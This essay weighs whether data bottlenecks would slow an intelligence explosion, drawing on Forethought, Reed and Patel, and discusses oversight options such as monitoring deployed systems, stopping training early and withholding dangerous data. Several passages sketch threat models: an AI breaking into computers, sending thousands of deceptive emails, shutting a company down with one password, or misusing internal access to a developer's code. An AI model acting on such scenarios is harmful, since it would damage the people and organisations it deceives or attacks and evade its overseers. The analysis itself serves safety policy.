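An AI that knew little about the world when it left the datacenter could still become dangerous if it then learned fast. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) relies on this possibility, and distinguishes a trained network from the procedure that trained it. A network trained on chess is no use at Go, but AlphaZero's training procedure works for both. The transformer, designed for text, also works for images, sound and controlling robots. So if an AI invented a highly sample-efficient training procedure using only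 digital tasks, the procedure would probably work on other tasks too.

The examples show that procedures transfer, but each new domain still required its own data. Forethought accepts that AI would have to collect data about real jobs. It estimates that if 1,000 people in each job recorded their screens and wore cameras for four months, AI would have about 300 years of experience in that job.

Whether 300 years is enough depends on how much the procedure improves. In a footnote, Forethought estimates that language models are trained on 100,000 to a million times as much text as a person processes in a lifetime. If an apprentice learns a job in three years, a machine that needed 100,000 times as much experience would need 300,000 years of recordings, while one that needed 100 times as much would need 300 years. The plan therefore requires AI to close most of the gap between the amounts of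 experience that machines and people need. That gap is probably smaller for any one job, because a model that can already read and use a computer has less left to learn.

Reed doubts that an isolated AI could invent such a procedure, because it would have no realistic set of problems on which to compare candidates. Forethought proposes developing the procedure on some digital tasks and then testing it on very different ones, such as accounting software, computer games and badly designed government systems. That seems a good answer for office work.

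The argument is less convincing where observation is slow. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* reports Reed's view of a plan to put a camera on every employee of TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker. Reed expects that gathering enough recordings to begin would take months, that the first attempt to use them would fail, and that many problems like these would add several years to a takeoff.

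Forethought concedes that data problems would slow AI research too. Today's models understand the transformer because people have written so much about it, and nobody will have written about a design that an AI has just invented. But it argues that these problems would lengthen each stage by a similar proportion. Two stages that would otherwise take four months and one month might take six months and six weeks, so progress would still accelerate.

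This works for a proportional delay but not for a fixed one. If every stage also required three months of observation that nobody could speed up, the two stages would take seven months and four months, and no later stage could take less than three. The unavoidable wait may be short in software research, where the experiments are programs, but it can last for years in medicine.

### Danger without every skill

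Reed's argument is about superintelligence in every field, but a system might be dangerous long before it reaches that level. In a footnote, Reed makes an exception for coding and for some marketing, communications and legal work, because AI companies do this work themselves and can learn from the results. These exceptions matter for safety. A system with superhuman programming skill could probably break into many computers and steal files containing information it couldn't have inferred. A system that communicated very well could persuade people to tell it things or act on its behalf, and it would get more practice from every conversation.

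*The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, a 2014 essay, gives a simple model of AI risk. It scores a system's social, spatial and scientific abilities and multiplies the scores to get its power. If developers could, with the same effort, build a system with scores of 10, 10 and 10 or one with scores of 100, 5 and 5, the balanced system would have a power of 1,000 and the lopsided one 2,500. The numbers are invented, but the most dangerous AI could well be one with minimal general ability and one overwhelming skill. One commenter objected that a narrow system can try only one kind of plan, while a general one can search through many. Another noted that a narrow system gains general ability as soon as it works with a person.

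Harmful goals may also require less information than useful ones. Running a large company well requires knowing thousands of things about its customers, staff and suppliers, but shutting it down for a week may take only an administrator's password. A program could also send thousands of deceptive emails in the twelve hours that a player of Twilight Imperium needs for one attempt, and only one of those emails has to work.

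### Knowledge that produces more knowledge

An AI can also add to its own knowledge by thinking. Suppose a model can answer easy questions immediately and harder ones by working through them. If it trains on the answers it worked out, it can then give those immediately too, and use its thinking time on harder questions. In this way, fluid intelligence produces new crystallized intelligence, which supports further thinking.

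The Go program AlphaGo, and later AlphaZero, improved through a loop of this kind. AlphaGo surpassed the best human players even though its basic search method stayed the same. A more general system might likewise become far more capable than people without a fundamentally better way of thinking. It might also discover a better way of thinking, which would speed up the loop, but it could need many rounds of ordinary discoveries first.

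A model can improve by training on its own conclusions only if something separates the good ones from the bad, as the rules of Go and proof checkers do. Otherwise it will learn its mistakes as well. To learn facts it can't infer, the model also needs observations. Each round of training then takes at least as long as the observation does, which might be seconds for a computer program, a season for a crop and years for a drug.

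A participant in an online discussion of AI timelines argued that adding knowledge improves an AI's performance less than adding intelligence does. On this account, developers have used massive amounts of knowledge to make up for mediocre intelligence, which is why AI has taken years to cross the range between a dull person and a brilliant one. Some earlier writers expected it to cross that range almost at once. If this account is right, a discovery that increased intelligence itself could cause a sudden jump in performance.

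Another participant supported this view by pointing out that people improve far more than programs do from playing 1,000 games of chess. A skeptic replied that developers have hardly tried to make programs learn from so few games, because they can easily generate more. The skeptic added that game-playing networks are roughly 100 times smaller than language models, and that larger networks tend to learn more from the same data.

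The claim is hard to assess in general because knowledge and intelligence have no common unit. Nobody can say whether doubling a model's training text is a bigger or smaller step than some change to its learning procedure. The claim is more plausible for today's models, which have read far more than any person but learn less from each page. They have more to gain from learning better than from reading more. A highly intelligent system with almost no data would gain more from additional data.

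### How much warning people would get

If an AI needs mostly compact theory, a single discovery could produce a dangerous system, perhaps in the hands of a small group. Tests on earlier systems would reveal little about the new one, so people would have to take precautions before they saw clear evidence of danger. If world-specific information matters more, AI should gain abilities field by field as the data come in, and people could track its progress.

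The answer may change forecasts by only a few years. Transformer describes the dispute between Reed and Tom Davidson of Forethought as mainly about when AI will transform the world. One side thinks this could begin within months of AI automating its own research, while the other thinks the necessary breakthroughs might take five years, 20 years or longer.

The need for information slows some of the ways AI could become dangerous, but it doesn't remove them, because AI systems can gather information while they work. Patel expects this kind of learning to be the main source of progress once AI reaches human level. Many copies of a system would do different jobs and pool what they learned. In an earlier post for Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel called the possible result a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion." It would happen in public rather than inside a datacenter, but it could still be fast.

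Patel doubts that having AI copies learn on the job would give one company a runaway lead. Competitors would adopt the method, and the millionth copy doing a job would learn less than the first thousand did. How much less depends on how much rare cases matter. Suppose something unusual happens in one job out of a million. If 1,000 copies each do ten jobs a day, they will see it about once every 100 days. A million copies will see it ten times a day, so they could soon have more experience of rare emergencies than any human expert.

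### Who controls the data

If missing data is the main obstacle, people and organizations that have the data gain power over AI companies. Reed thinks they have far more of this power than they realize. Reed cites Ukraine as a country already using that power, and suggests that Europe could do the same with data from its science and industry.

Some data owners may refuse to sell even when everyone could profit from a sale. Forethought imagines a sandwich industry in which Bread Corp, Butter Corp and Cheese Corp each make $1 a year. If all three sell their data to an AI company, the industry makes $9, so an equal split would give them at most $3 each. If only two sell, the industry makes $5, but the third company can demand $4 because its data is scarce. Each company would therefore prefer to be the one that holds out, so the deal may collapse.

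Forethought still expects most companies in competitive industries to let AI developers train on their data. For example, a company could let a developer use its data to train a model that no rival could use. Once one company had such a model, its rivals would find it hard to compete without one.

AI developers could also avoid the bargaining by going into business themselves. Reed thinks they may take over one industry after another to get the experience each provides. The companies that already have the strongest models would then control the data too. If compact theory is enough, most of this bargaining matters little, and power goes to whoever makes the key discovery and has the computers to use it.

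### Which systems to watch

Reed suggests that people who work on AI policy may be wrong to focus increasingly on internal deployment, in which a company uses a system for its own work, often before releasing it. If AI has to learn most skills in the wider economy, regulators should give more attention to the systems already working there, especially any that keep learning. A test before release would reveal little about what a system that keeps learning could do a year later, so regulators would have to repeat it. They would also need to know which developers pool experience from many customers, and which have obtained data on dangerous subjects such as weapons design.

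But internal systems still need watching. AI research is a real task, and a developer's staff can give its models constant practice and feedback on it. Reed's argument is therefore weakest for the skills internal systems are most likely to have. These systems may also have access to the developer's code and computers, so they could do serious harm without knowing much about the rest of the world.

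On the threshold view, the critical moment may come during training, before anyone uses the system. Ruthenis considers a plan in which developers examine a network repeatedly as it trains and stop training as soon as general reasoning appears. They could then study a weak version of it. Developers would need much better tools for reading a network's internal workings, and they would have to know what general reasoning looks like there.

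Developers can also try to limit a system by withholding information, for instance by removing papers about dangerous viruses from its training text. This should work best for facts that are hard to infer and hard to find. It offers less protection if the system can search the internet, run experiments or persuade someone to help. A system working in thousands of laboratories and hospitals may also come across much of the missing information.
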